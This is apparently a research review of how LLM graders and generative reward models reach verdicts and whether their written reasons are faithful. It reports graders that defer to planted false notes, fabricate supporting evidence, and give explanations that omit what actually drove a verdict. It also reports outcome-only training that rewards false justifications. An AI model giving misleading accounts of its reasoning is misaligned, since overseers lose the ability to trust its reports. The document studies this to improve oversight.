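The graders were easier to sway when the prompt named criteria than when it asked only for a verdict. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that an assertive tone earns undeserved credit on criteria such as fluency. If so, graders can use a criterion to justify an irrelevant preference, counting padding as "completeness" and bluster as "accuracy". But the design of the criteria prompt may partly explain the result. As printed, it asks for the verdict before the explanation, so the graders may have decided before they wrote anything about the criteria. They also gave one overall verdict, whereas many rubric systems ask for a separate verdict on each criterion.

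Fixing the evidence first nearly eliminated the shifts, partly because the graders then rarely picked a winner. When they saw no labels, they declared a tie in 82% to 94% of cases, while graders giving a direct verdict never did. Ties were usually correct, since two people who checked a sample of 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. Still, a grader that almost always declares a tie makes few choices that a label could change, and these near-identical pairs don't test whether it would notice a real difference. If it missed real differences during training, the policy would learn nothing from them.

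The study reports no confidence intervals. When the researchers swapped the labels, the graders giving direct verdicts moved against the labels, which a simple preference for one label can't explain.

### Reasons written after the verdict

In their label experiments, both studies by Marioriyad and colleagues asked for the verdict first and the reason second. Language models write in order, so a reason written after the verdict cannot have influenced it and can at best be an accurate report of what did. The reasons' failure to mention the labels is therefore weak evidence about a grader that reasons before it decides, though it does count against any system that stores a verdict followed by a justification.

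Reasoning written before an answer can affect that answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. One item in each list, such as Einstein, appeared more than 99% of the time. When the researchers inserted a thought into the model's reasoning telling it to leave that item out, the item's average frequency fell to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the wording.

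They then asked the models why they had left the item out. The models disclosed the inserted thought only 1% to 18% of the time if it was absurd, such as avoiding Einstein out of hatred for humans, and 14% to 71% of the time if it was reasonable. When they didn't disclose it, they tended to give unrelated reasons, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. An explanation requested after a grader's verdict may therefore omit what influenced it, so it is worth keeping the reasoning the grader wrote beforehand.

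Reasoning written before the verdict can be incomplete too. *Context Over Content* (2026) kept 1,520 responses fixed and varied one sentence in the prompt about the consequences of the verdict. Graders became more lenient without acknowledging the sentence in their chains of thought. Asking for reasons first lets those reasons affect the verdict, but it doesn't ensure that they include everything else that affected it.

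### Newer graders and narrower questions

The label experiments are also somewhat artificial, since no developer tells a grader that a response dates from 1950. Padding and an assertive tone are more realistic cues because a policy can easily learn to produce them, and Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning without planting any cue. A more serious limitation is that the graders were old or small and compared whole responses instead of checking one criterion at a time.

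Newer models are still sensitive to labels. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model rated selections of 20 story ideas from 1 to 7 on originality, dimensionality, coherence and tellability. Every idea was a sentence from a fixed list, so there was no writing style to recognise. Average scores on each criterion were 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when the prompt described a selection as the grader's own than when it credited another model, regardless of who had made the selection. The effect was in the same direction for all ten models. They scored all four criteria in a single call, so one overall impression may have raised all the scores. The figures also cover only the scores, not the justifications that came with them.

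In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied graders that see a record of an AI agent's work and can use tools to check the result, for example by querying a database. The researchers added a note falsely claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and judged it a failure or a success. For some graders and tasks, the note reversed up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it. In one case, the grader confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved correctly but still failed the work.

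A panel of three language models compared the overturned verdicts with the original ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, it found that in 67% and 75% of cases, respectively, the grader had investigated properly and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the note. The written record is useful in these cases because a careful reader can see that the verdict doesn't match the evidence. In other cases the grader made up evidence or requirements that supported the note, so the record would mislead a reader who trusted it.

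Brown and colleagues also ran a test closer to grading by separate criteria, in which Sonnet 4.6 reviewed failed work and marked each of seven or nine types of error as present or absent. A note asserting that an error was present moved these verdicts far more than a note asking the grader to check for it. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as filler text of the same length. So a confident false claim can still sway a recent grader when it answers narrow yes-or-no questions. None of these studies measured how often a 2026 model mentions such a cue when it explains its verdict on a single criterion, so rationales may be more faithful in that setting.

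In the same study, making Sonnet 4.6 list what the task required and cite something specific it had observed for each item reduced the share of correct verdicts overturned by the note only from 18% to 16%. A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts cut that share to 5%. But notes sometimes help, and the instruction also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected, from 30% to 12%.

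Tapwal and colleagues had better results, possibly because their graders had to finish and freeze their notes before scoring. Sonnet 4.6 could cite the right evidence and still give more weight to the expert's supposed opinion. The tasks, graders and cues also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. It does indicate that a rationale can cite evidence accurately even when that evidence did not determine the verdict.

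*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that adding completely irrelevant information barely changed the accuracy of most safety graders. Graders may be better at ignoring a distraction than a suggestion about what the verdict should be. But accuracy is an average, so it can stay the same while some verdicts change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

### Changing the facts that a reason names

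Planting a cue shows whether a rationale leaves out one known influence, but not whether the reasons it gives affected the verdict. Checking whether those reasons agree with the ones people would give measures only plausibility. A stricter test is to change the facts the rationale names and grade the response again. Suppose a grader credits the museum curator's list with a sense of intrigue because it describes a sealed tomb. If that reason is right, removing the description should make the verdict less favourable, unless something else in the list was enough to earn the credit.

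Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, split this test in two. A factor is necessary if changing it changes the output, and sufficient if keeping it while removing the other changeable information preserves the output. They estimate necessity as

$$\text{PN}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[M\left(x_{-f}^{(t)}\right) \neq y\right]$$

where M is the model, *y* is its original output, x₋f is the input with factor *f* changed, M(x₋f) is the model's output for that changed input, and *n* is the number of valid trials, at most three. The expression in brackets counts as 1 when the output changes and 0 when it doesn't. Sufficiency is the share of trials in which the output stays the same after everything changeable except *f* has gone.

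Suppose a grader rates a prompt's risk at 4 out of 5, giving a jailbreak attempt (text meant to get around a model's safety rules) as its main reason and a request for illegal advice as its second. The researchers delete the jailbreak attempt and have the grader score the prompt three times. It returns 4 each time, so the jailbreak attempt's necessity is 0. They then restore it and delete the request for illegal advice. The grader returns 2, 3 and 2, so the request's necessity is 1. The grader named two real features of the prompt, but its main reason did not affect the score.

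Pawar and colleagues tested eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. In one task, each model rated the risk of 100 prompts and ranked the three features it said had most influenced its rating. The prompts combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages. The stated order agreed only moderately with the measured effects, with average correlations of 0.43 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency, where 1 is perfect agreement. Models cited jailbreak attempts, when present, more often than any other feature, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the rating more. Deleting the passage that a model ranked third changed its rating 22% of the time on average, while deleting the most influential passage it hadn't named changed the rating 37% of the time.

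The second task was to match a client with a financial adviser, using 18 facts about the client. In about 58% of cases, an unnamed fact had a higher necessity score than the weakest of the three named facts, compared with 26% for the risk ratings. Part of the difference arises because very few risky passages can go unnamed when a prompt has only three or four.

As in the label experiments, the models gave their decision before their reasons. Letting the model reason beforehand seems to help it choose which factors to name. With reasoning turned off, 76% of GPT-5.4's explanations in the adviser task left out a factor with a higher sufficiency score than one it named. At the highest reasoning setting, the share fell to 40%, and for the risk ratings it fell from 25% to 3%. The model's ranking of the factors did not improve as steadily.

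*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar comparison for 314 cases in which a model's stated main factor differed from the one inferred from a statistical analysis of its choices. Removing the stated factor changed the choice 36% of the time, and removing the inferred one changed it 59% of the time. The stated reasons were a worse guide than the statistics, but they were still informative, even in cases selected because the two disagreed.

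A rationale can also fail the necessity test and still be true. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives an example based on US public housing rules. A family has assets above the limit and owns a suitable home, and either fact alone rules it out. A language model explaining the refusal mentions only the assets. The explanation is correct, but if the family reduces its assets and reapplies, it will be refused again. In general, changing the facts named in an explanation can reverse a decision only if they include at least one fact from every set that would be enough by itself to produce that decision.

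Arunkumar's models were explaining a rule system's decisions, not their own verdicts, but the same problem arises with graders. If a criterion forbids factual errors and a response contains two, a grader that fails the response and names one of them has given a true reason. Yet correcting that error should not change the verdict, because the other error remains. The sufficiency test handles this case, because a response with only the named error should still fail. Asking for every reason also helps. When Arunkumar asked models to list all the rules behind a refusal, every open model with much room for improvement did better.

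Asking a second model whether an explanation is correct isn't enough to check it. Three models rated 84% to 89% of Arunkumar's explanations at 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, but these ratings were little better than chance at identifying the explanations where changing the named facts could reverse the decision. When asked whether changing those facts would reverse the decision, GPT-6 Luna identified these explanations almost perfectly.

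Testing a rationale properly takes several more calls to the grader for each factor, so developers will probably test a sample instead of every reward. They also need to know exactly what to change, which is hard to tell from a free-form explanation. Pawar and colleagues compared free wording with a fixed list of factor names. When they repeated the same risk-rating question, 86% of the stated reasons changed with free wording and 24% with the fixed list. Much of that difference is paraphrase, but paraphrase also makes testing harder. A rubric makes testing easier because it ties each verdict to a named criterion, and the grader can cite the passage in the response that it relied on. A researcher can then edit that passage and see whether the verdict changes.

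## How much of the score is settled inside the grader rather than by the written criteria?

A written criterion rarely determines the verdict by itself. A grader that checks a response for "a sense of intrigue" has to decide what counts as intrigue and how much is enough. Human examiners have this discretion too, so the useful question is how much a grader has. Researchers can estimate this without relying on the grader's explanations, by comparing its scores with one another or by varying the criteria, the response or the grader and seeing how the verdict changes.

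### Overall scores that don't follow from the marks

Some graders mark a response on each criterion and then give an overall score. If the criteria settle the score, the marks should predict it. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. The grader compared two responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each criterion should count, and gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale. The researchers then looked for the weights that best predicted the verdict from the marks:

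$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here o_i is the overall verdict on comparison *i*, f_ij is the mark on criterion *j*, β_j is the fitted weight of that criterion, β_0 is a constant, and ε_i is whatever the marks fail to predict. The explained variance is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

where ô_i is the predicted verdict and ō is the average verdict. An R² of 1 means that the marks fully determine the verdict, and an R² of 0 means that they are no help in predicting it.

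Suppose two graders give four responses the same marks but different overall scores (the numbers are invented):

| Response | Mark on every criterion | Overall score, grader X | Overall score, grader Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Responses 1 and 2 have identical marks, so any formula based on the marks must predict the same score for both, and the best prediction is the average of their actual scores. For grader X, the predictions are 1.5 for the first two responses and 4.5 for the others. Each is off by 0.5, so the squared errors add up to 1. The squared distances of the scores from their mean of 3 add up to 10, so R² is 1 − 1/10 = 0.90. For grader Y, the predictions are 2.5 and 3.5, each is off by 1.5, the squared errors add up to 9, and R² is 0.10. Grader Y scored response 2 higher than response 3 for some reason its marks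 don't show.

The real graders covered most of this range, even when the formula could include squares and products of the marks. R² was 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.55 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 0.48 for QwQ-32B when it reasoned before answering. DeepSeek-R1-32B reached 0.29 with reasoning and about 0.10 without it.

Hidden considerations may not explain all of the variation in scores that the marks don't predict. Some of it is probably random. The instructions also told graders to consider the weights for each kind of query, but the formula fits one set of weights to all queries. A grader that gave conciseness more weight on some queries than on others would therefore have a lower R² even though it followed the instructions. The study also covers only one benchmark and uses graders that are now old, so its figures are a poor guide to what a current model would do.

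Human graders can come much closer to an R² of 1. *Autorubric* reports a similar regression for teaching assistants who graded chemistry exams against a checklist, and R² was at least 0.985 on three of the four questions. On the fourth it was 0.54, partly because the assistants graded 13 students' answers as a whole and gave them full marks without ticking any of the criteria.

This gap between marks and total can't arise when code computes the total, because the verdicts and weights then determine the reward exactly. But the grader still has discretion over each verdict, and the reward would follow from the verdicts just as exactly if they were random.

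A single general impression can also produce every mark in the table. In the data of Feuer and colleagues, the rank correlations between criteria mostly exceeded 0.93, so the marks for correctness, style and the rest carried almost the same information. Adding the five marks in code would yield something close to one overall impression. The graders had given all the marks in one pass, which might have raised the correlations. When the researchers asked for the criteria one at a time, the raw scores changed a lot, but the ranking of the models under test stayed the same.

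Anyone who has the stored marks and scores can run this regression without calling the grader again, or can look for responses with equal marks but unequal scores. Neither a single record nor a leaderboard reveals the problem. When Feuer and colleagues applied the regression to the benchmark's final rankings, which pool many verdicts, R² was 0.998, which on its own would suggest that the graders followed their criteria almost perfectly. The lower figures matter more for training, where each response gets its own reward.

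### Turning the response or the criterion around

When a reward consists of separate yes-or-no verdicts, researchers can't predict each verdict from finer marks, because there are none. They can instead change the input so that the correct verdict changes. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues did this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) with medical conversations and criteria from HealthBench, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as the grader.

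In one experiment, the researchers kept the criterion fixed and reversed the response. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one response meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it, and the researchers checked the pairs by hand. In the other experiment, they kept responses from Gemma and Llama fixed and had Mistral rewrite the criterion to ask for the opposite.

| Grader's two verdicts | Response reversed | Criterion reversed (Gemma) | Criterion reversed (Llama) |
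|---|---|---|---|
| Changed as expected | 37.7% | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Changed the wrong way | 17.8% | – | – |
| "Met" both times | 21.7% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| "Not met" both times | 22.7% | 82.4% | 64.7% |

The grader did poorly on the response reversals. Adding up the rows shows that it marked the criterion as met for 59% of the responses written to satisfy it and 40% of those written to violate it, so the content of the response made some difference, but not much. Some of the errors may be noise, since the paper lists a sampling temperature of 1, which makes a model's output vary from run to run, and reports no repeat runs. Some of Mistral's responses may also have failed to satisfy or violate the criterion as intended, despite the check.

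The criterion reversals are weaker evidence, although their results look even worse. If a criterion requires a response to recommend a certain drug, its opposite might require the response to advise against it. A response that never mentions the drug fails both, so "not met" is the correct verdict each time. Almost all the unchanged verdicts were of this kind, and the verdict was rarely "met" both times, which would be much harder to defend. Without knowing how many of the rewritten criteria were strict negations, one can't tell how many of the unchanged verdicts were mistakes.

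Newer graders do seem to handle clear reversals of the response. In October 2026, Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, ran a preliminary check on five graders: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The check included 15 pairs of invented responses, one clearly good and one clearly bad. A grader passed if it never preferred the bad response and scored the two equally in at most one pair. All five eventually passed, although GPT-6 Luna first failed at its lowest reasoning setting, and Han and Kim added the allowance for one tie after Haiku produced one. The pairs were easy by design, so passing rules out only the crudest failures.

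By comparing a verdict with the response, a reader can catch an outright mistake, such as a criterion marked "not met" when the response plainly gives the required advice. The record can't show whether the grader would have returned the same verdict for the opposite criterion, so checking that requires running the grader again with the opposite criterion.

### Guessing the verdict without the response

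Bagaria and colleagues also tested how well one can predict a verdict from the criterion alone. They trained a small classifier on the text of tens of thousands of HealthBench criteria, each paired with the grader's verdict on a response, without showing it the responses or the conversations. Most verdicts went the same way, so always guessing the more common one would have looked accurate. They therefore also report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on "met" and "not met" verdicts, which would be 0.50 for that strategy. The classifier scored between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the responses.

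The grader may be reacting to the wording of a criterion instead of applying it. The criteria it marked as not met were longer on average and more often contained words such as "not" and "fails".

The classifier may also succeed because some criteria are harder to satisfy than others. Most responses will mention seeing a doctor, and few will mention an uncommon drug interaction. A classifier that learns this can predict many verdicts without reading the responses, even if the grader is flawless. Long criteria probably require more, so responses would fail them more often under any grader. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty could explain the association, and they ran the reversals partly to address this. The response reversals show that this grader often missed what it should have detected, but not how much of the classifier's success came from those misses. A more direct comparison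 would train the same classifier on physicians' verdicts. If it predicted those equally well, being able to predict verdicts from the wording of the criteria would no longer be evidence against the grader.

Predictable verdicts matter for training, whatever their cause. If a criterion gets "not met" for nearly every response, it hardly affects which response earns the higher reward, however large its weight. Someone reading only the rubric might think the criterion important because of its weight, and would need the stored verdicts to see how little it varies between responses.

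### Renumbering the scale

Some criteria use a scale, such as 1 for poor to 5 for excellent. The numbers are only labels for the descriptions beside them, so a grader that follows the descriptions should reach the same judgment if 1 means excellent and 5 means poor. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested seven graders this way. They converted each score *s* from the reversed scale back to the usual one with

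$$\tilde{s} = s_{\min} + s_{\max} - s$$

A response that earned a 4 on the usual scale should earn a 2 on the reversed one, which converts back to 4 (1 + 5 − 2). If the grader gives it a 4 again, the converted score is 2, and the response has dropped from good to fairly poor because the labels changed.

Graders also change their scores when nothing has changed, so the researchers ran the original scale twice to measure this. The effect of renumbering is the agreement between those two runs minus the agreement between the original and reversed scales. These are the results for five of the graders on SummEval, a set of news summaries:

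| Grader | Same score when rerun | Same score when renumbered | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 65% | 25 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98% | 81% | 17 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78% | 71% | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 78% | 3 |

The difference exceeded 2 points in 30 of the 35 combinations of grader and benchmark. GPT-5.4 did far better on the summaries than GPT-4o-mini, but newer models weren't reliably better. Gemma-4-31B, a 2026 model, had the largest difference among the open models on every benchmark. A larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one on four of the five benchmarks. GPT-5.4 had a difference of about 16 points on a benchmark with a ten-point scale, although longer scales make exact agreement harder.

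Gemma's row shows why rerunning a grader may not reveal a problem with its scores. An auditor who doubted a score would probably run the grader again, and Gemma would return the same score 98% of the time, partly because it favors particular numbers. Reading the response is unlikely to expose this problem either, because reasonable people can disagree about whether a summary deserves a 3 or a 4.

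Renumbering tended to matter less for criteria that the grader could check against a source. For six of the seven graders, it mattered least for whether a summary's claims matched the article, and most for the summary's coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues offer the link to checkability only as a hypothesis, because safety criteria were among the most affected on another benchmark even though they were fairly explicit. Scoring each response with the numbering in both directions and averaging the scores makes the result less dependent on either numbering. This also slightly improved agreement with human ratings of individual responses in 13 of 14 comparisons, but it doubles the amount of grading.

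The study didn't cover yes-or-no verdicts, which avoid numbered levels but still require the grader to convert a judgment into an output. The grader can make mistakes in that step too. Under one HealthBench criterion, a response fails if it asks the user follow-up questions. In Han and Kim's preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that a response did ask such questions and should fail, then recorded the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna made the same error at its lowest reasoning setting, without writing an explanation. Someone who read Haiku's explanation would have noticed the contradiction, but anyone who saw only the verdicts would have wrongly concluded that the response asked no questions.

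### One rubric, two graders

The written criteria don't fully settle the verdicts, because two competent graders can apply them differently. *Autorubric* compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as graders of research reports by three AI systems. AI researchers had written separate yes-or-no criteria for each of the 65 questions. The two graders agreed in 78.5% of 2,793 pairs of verdicts.

Two graders would often agree by luck, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

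$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected from how often each grader says "met". Here p_e works out at about 0.54, so kappa is (0.785 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or 0.53. The graders achieved a little over half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

In three quarters of the 600 disagreements, Gemini marked the criterion as met and Claude didn't. As a result, the reports by OpenAI's system averaged 0.77 under Gemini and 0.62 under Claude, with the same criteria, weights and formula. The graders also put the three systems in the same order on only 15 of the 65 questions. This matters more for training than uniform leniency, which would do little harm because training depends on how responses score relative to each other. The graders disagreed more often on criteria that called for critical analysis (28%) than on the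 few that asked for a list of items (15%).

Stronger graders still disagree. Han and Kim's five graders applied HealthBench criteria to medical responses, mostly at low reasoning settings. Their agreement was 0.375 on Krippendorff's alpha, which works for more than two graders and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Little of the disagreement was random, because each grader applied the criteria in a fairly consistent way that differed from the others. When the researchers repeated the grading, Claude Opus 5.5's verdicts changed only 3.3% of the time, and those of GPT-6 Luna, the least stable grader, changed only 8.6% of the time.

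One possible remedy is to rewrite the unclear clauses, and Han and Kim had Claude Opus 5.5 do this for those on which the graders disagreed most. For news summaries, agreement among the graders (alpha) rose from 0.577 to 0.646, while rewriting other clauses in the same way had almost no effect. But the graders didn't detectably agree more with human experts. Claude could identify that a clause had several readings but not which one the experts intended, so it may have chosen the wrong one. On HealthBench, the rewriting didn't detectably raise agreement even among the graders, perhaps because it covered only 5 of the 34 kinds of criteria.

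Agreement between graders is weak evidence that they are right. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three language models and a classifier applied the same criteria to seven sets of texts rated on ordered levels. On all seven, the graders agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. Raising the language models' reasoning effort or using each company's more expensive model did not change this.

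Part of the reason may be that human raters follow conventions that the criteria don't state. On essays by English learners, 36% of the human ratings were in the top two of five levels, but none of the three language models or the classifier's two versions used those levels more than 4.2% of the time. The raters may have judged the essays by what one can expect of a learner, a standard that is easy to leave out of written criteria. However, using the same criteria, another classifier, Perplexity's Decider, matched the human ratings about as often as individual raters matched one another. The written criteria were apparently enough for Decider, though it may have picked up rating habits from its training data.

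A table of one grader's verdicts can be complete without showing where another grader would have disagreed. Adding a second grader reveals many of the criteria that leave room for interpretation, but not those that both graders misinterpret in the same way.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Even when a grader and a human expert agree on a verdict, the grader may have found a different fault. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied whether medical responses left out something a patient needed to know. They compared the verdicts and reasons of three graders (Llama 3.3 70B, a medical model called OpenBioLLM, and GPT-5 Mini) with clinicians' notes and criteria.

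In 8,725 cases, the grader and the clinicians both found the response incomplete. The grader named the same main omission as the clinicians in only 24.6% of these cases. Their reasons partly overlapped in 45.2% and had nothing in common in 30.2%. In one case, the clinician noted that a response about lifting weights during pregnancy didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The grader instead noted that the response didn't list warning signs or conditions, such as preeclampsia, that make weightlifting unsafe.

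In these percentages, a grader that found the clinician's omission and several others still counted as a match, so graders weren't marked down for thoroughness. The percentages depend on how GPT-5 Mini sorted the reasons into the three groups, which it did after seeing a few examples labelled by the researchers. The clinicians' assessment of the HealthBench cases was also partly automated, because GPT-4.1 had checked a prepared answer against criteria that clinicians had written.

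Many of the shared verdicts were probably coincidences. A grader that marks many responses incomplete will often agree with a clinician without detecting the same problem, and these graders could barely distinguish complete responses from incomplete ones. Given one of each, they would have scored the complete one higher 49% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

An audit that compared only verdicts would count all 8,725 cases as successes. The difference matters in training because the policy learns to produce whatever the grader rewards. In the pregnancy example, a response could earn a better verdict by adding a paragraph on preeclampsia without mentioning falling weights. The grader's written reason is useful here even if it isn't faithful, because a clinician can see that it omits the danger.

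The graders in this comparison worked from broad instructions, such as checking whether the answer omits anything it shouldn't, or from checklists they had written themselves. DeLucia and colleagues left out the cases in which graders used HealthBench's clinician-written checklists, because the clinicians' verdicts came from the same checklists. Graders agreed more closely with one another when they used these specific checklists, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.77 between their scores, compared with low to moderate correlations in every other setting. With a criterion such as "warns against weights that could fall on the abdomen", the grader only has to check whether the warning is there, because the clinician has already decided that it matters and anyone can read that decision in the rubric.

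## Do reward models that write out their reasoning close the gap?

A generative reward model trains on preference data, as an ordinary learned reward model does, but writes an analysis before giving its verdict. It is meant to combine the readability of a rubric with a learned model's ability to pick up preferences that nobody managed to put into words.

Some leading developers now use reward models that write out their reasoning. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), the developers of DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese language model, replaced bare scores with a generative reward model guided by rubrics. The developers of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, use a judge that writes its own rubric. If the written analysis explained the verdict, people could read why a response earned its reward without writing the criteria first. Whether the analysis explains the verdict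 depends largely on how the reward model learned to write it.

### How a reward model learns to write an analysis

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, started from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, and prompted it to compare pairs of responses. In the simpler version, the model writes no analysis, and the researchers read its choice from the probabilities it assigns to the two possible answers. In the other version, it writes out its reasoning and then states which response is better.

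Training the second version requires no human explanations. The model writes several analyses of each pair of responses, each ending in a verdict. Training then makes the analyses that chose the response people preferred more likely relative to the others.

On new pairs from the same dataset, the trained model picked the response people preferred 73.9% of the time, about as often as an ordinary reward model built on the same language model. It did better than the ordinary model on unfamiliar material. After training only on mathematics, code and logic, it scored 87.2% on the reasoning questions in RewardBench, a separate benchmark, while the ordinary reward model did worse than chance.

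The analyses can also reveal poor judging. When a user asked for two ocean animals, the untrained model preferred a response that named three, because it was more detailed. The trained model noted that the user had asked for two. But each verdict in the results above was a majority vote over 32 analyses, so no single analysis explains it.

Two designs from 2025 add criteria to the analysis. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built DeepSeek-GRM, which writes principles suited to the request, critiques each response against them and gives it a score from 1 to 10. To get a finer score, they sample up to 32 sets of principles and critiques and add up the scores. They also train a second model to pick the better half of the critiques, and count only the scores from those. This filtering raised the average result on four benchmarks from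 71.0 to 72.8. However, the second model is an ordinary reward model, so a person who read all 16 critiques that counted still wouldn't learn why the other 16 were excluded.

The reward model in *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) judges conversation and problem solving differently. For a problem in mathematics or code, it works out its own solution and compares the responses with it. For conversation, it writes a rubric with weights, explains why it chose them, quotes the responses and names a winner. The largest version averaged 81.5% on three benchmarks, against 78.8% for the best ordinary reward model in the comparison, which was about twice its size. However, the weights are only part of the text, and no code uses them to calculate the verdict. The reader therefore can't recompute it, just as with the single overall ratings that Gunjal and colleagues tested.

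Later work has extended both ideas. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, describes a trend toward stating criteria before judging, and *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) describes a push for ever longer analyses. Listing criteria or writing more does not by itself make an explanation more faithful.

### What a reward for the verdict leaves open

DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 are reward models trained partly with reinforcement learning. Each model writes an analysis and a verdict, and receives +1 if the verdict agrees with the human label and −1 if it doesn't. The content of the analysis doesn't affect this reward.

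Suppose people preferred response A, and the reward model writes four analyses:

| Analysis | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a real error in B | A | +1 |
| Praises A's friendly tone | A | +1 |
| Claims that B contains an error that isn't there | A | +1 |
| Finds the real error in B but prefers B's style | B | −1 |

The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, which is 0.5 here. The first three analyses all received rewards 0.5 above it, so training encourages the false claim as much as the accurate finding. It discourages the fourth analysis, including the part that was right.

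Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, make the same point formally. If a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward on a comparison *x* is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \pi(v^\star \mid x) = \sum_r \pi(r, v^\star \mid x)$$

where v* is the correct verdict, *r* runs over every analysis the model might write, and π(r, v*|x) is the probability that it writes *r* and then gives that verdict. Only the total matters. Two reward models that are right 80% of the time earn the same reward, even if one always gives sound reasons and the other never does.

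The reasons can still be good. Careful analysis should often lead to better verdicts, and when it does, training will favour it. This is probably why it helps that RM-R1 solves a problem before judging the answers. But training favours the analysis only indirectly, and not at all where the model can reach the right verdict without it.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how often this happens on 40 puzzles and calculation tasks. They cut a model's reasoning short at successive points, forced it to answer, and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full reasoning. If cutting the reasoning makes no difference, the answer doesn't depend on it. After training that rewarded only correct answers, a three-billion-parameter model's answers depended less on its reasoning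 than before on 19 tasks. On 18 tasks, the difference in probability ended close to zero.

The reasoning reliably became more important only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On tasks where it mattered little in the end, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. Adding a reward for reasoning that affected the answer fixed much of the problem without lowering accuracy. None of the tasks involved comparing responses, so the figures may not carry over to reward models, but they suggest that a written analysis is most likely to have little effect on the verdict when the verdict is easy.

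Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek tested a hybrid reward model that writes a critique and then uses a separate layer to produce a score. When they sampled it repeatedly, the critiques changed a lot but the scores varied little. Either the critiques expressed the same opinion in different words, or they didn't have much influence on the score.

The examples that reward models imitate before reinforcement learning can make the problem worse. For RM-R1, the researchers told a stronger model, such as o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which response had won and asked it to explain why. RM-R1 then learned to write such justifications before its verdicts, although the examples were written after the winner was known. DeepSeek's researchers gave their model similar hints on some examples and noticed that its critiques sometimes took shortcuts. Mahan and colleagues also tried training a model on justifications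 of a known winner. It did well on familiar data but worse on RewardBench than it had before this training, perhaps because the justifications were unlike what the model would have written itself.

### Comparing a model's reasons with an expert's

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) on Alibaba's Qwen team tested whether reward models reach the right verdicts for the reasons people give. They started with a dataset in which experts had compared responses and explained their choices. They sampled 250 comparisons from each of four areas and had GPT-5 split each explanation into specific points, leaving out general remarks. They kept the comparisons with three to seven points.

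The model under test lists its own reasons in order of importance before its verdict. Another language model compares the two lists and scores each possible match from 0 to 1. Each reason can count in only one match, so a vague remark such as "A ignores the instructions" can't earn credit for several specific points. Rationale consistency is the average share of the expert's reasons that the model recovered:

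$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{n_k}$$

where N is the number of comparisons, S_k is the highest total match score possible on comparison *k*, and n_k is the number of reasons the expert gave.

In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements for a game called Tips, with a 100-character limit and a mention of playing in advance to relieve stress. The expert preferred response B and made four points: A left out the name, used hashtags and broke the limit, while B left out playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 also chose B and found three of the four points, scoring 75%. The smaller o3-mini chose B too, but scored zero. It praised B's emoji and clear labels, and credited B for a heading that described its ads as under 100 characters, but didn't check A's length.

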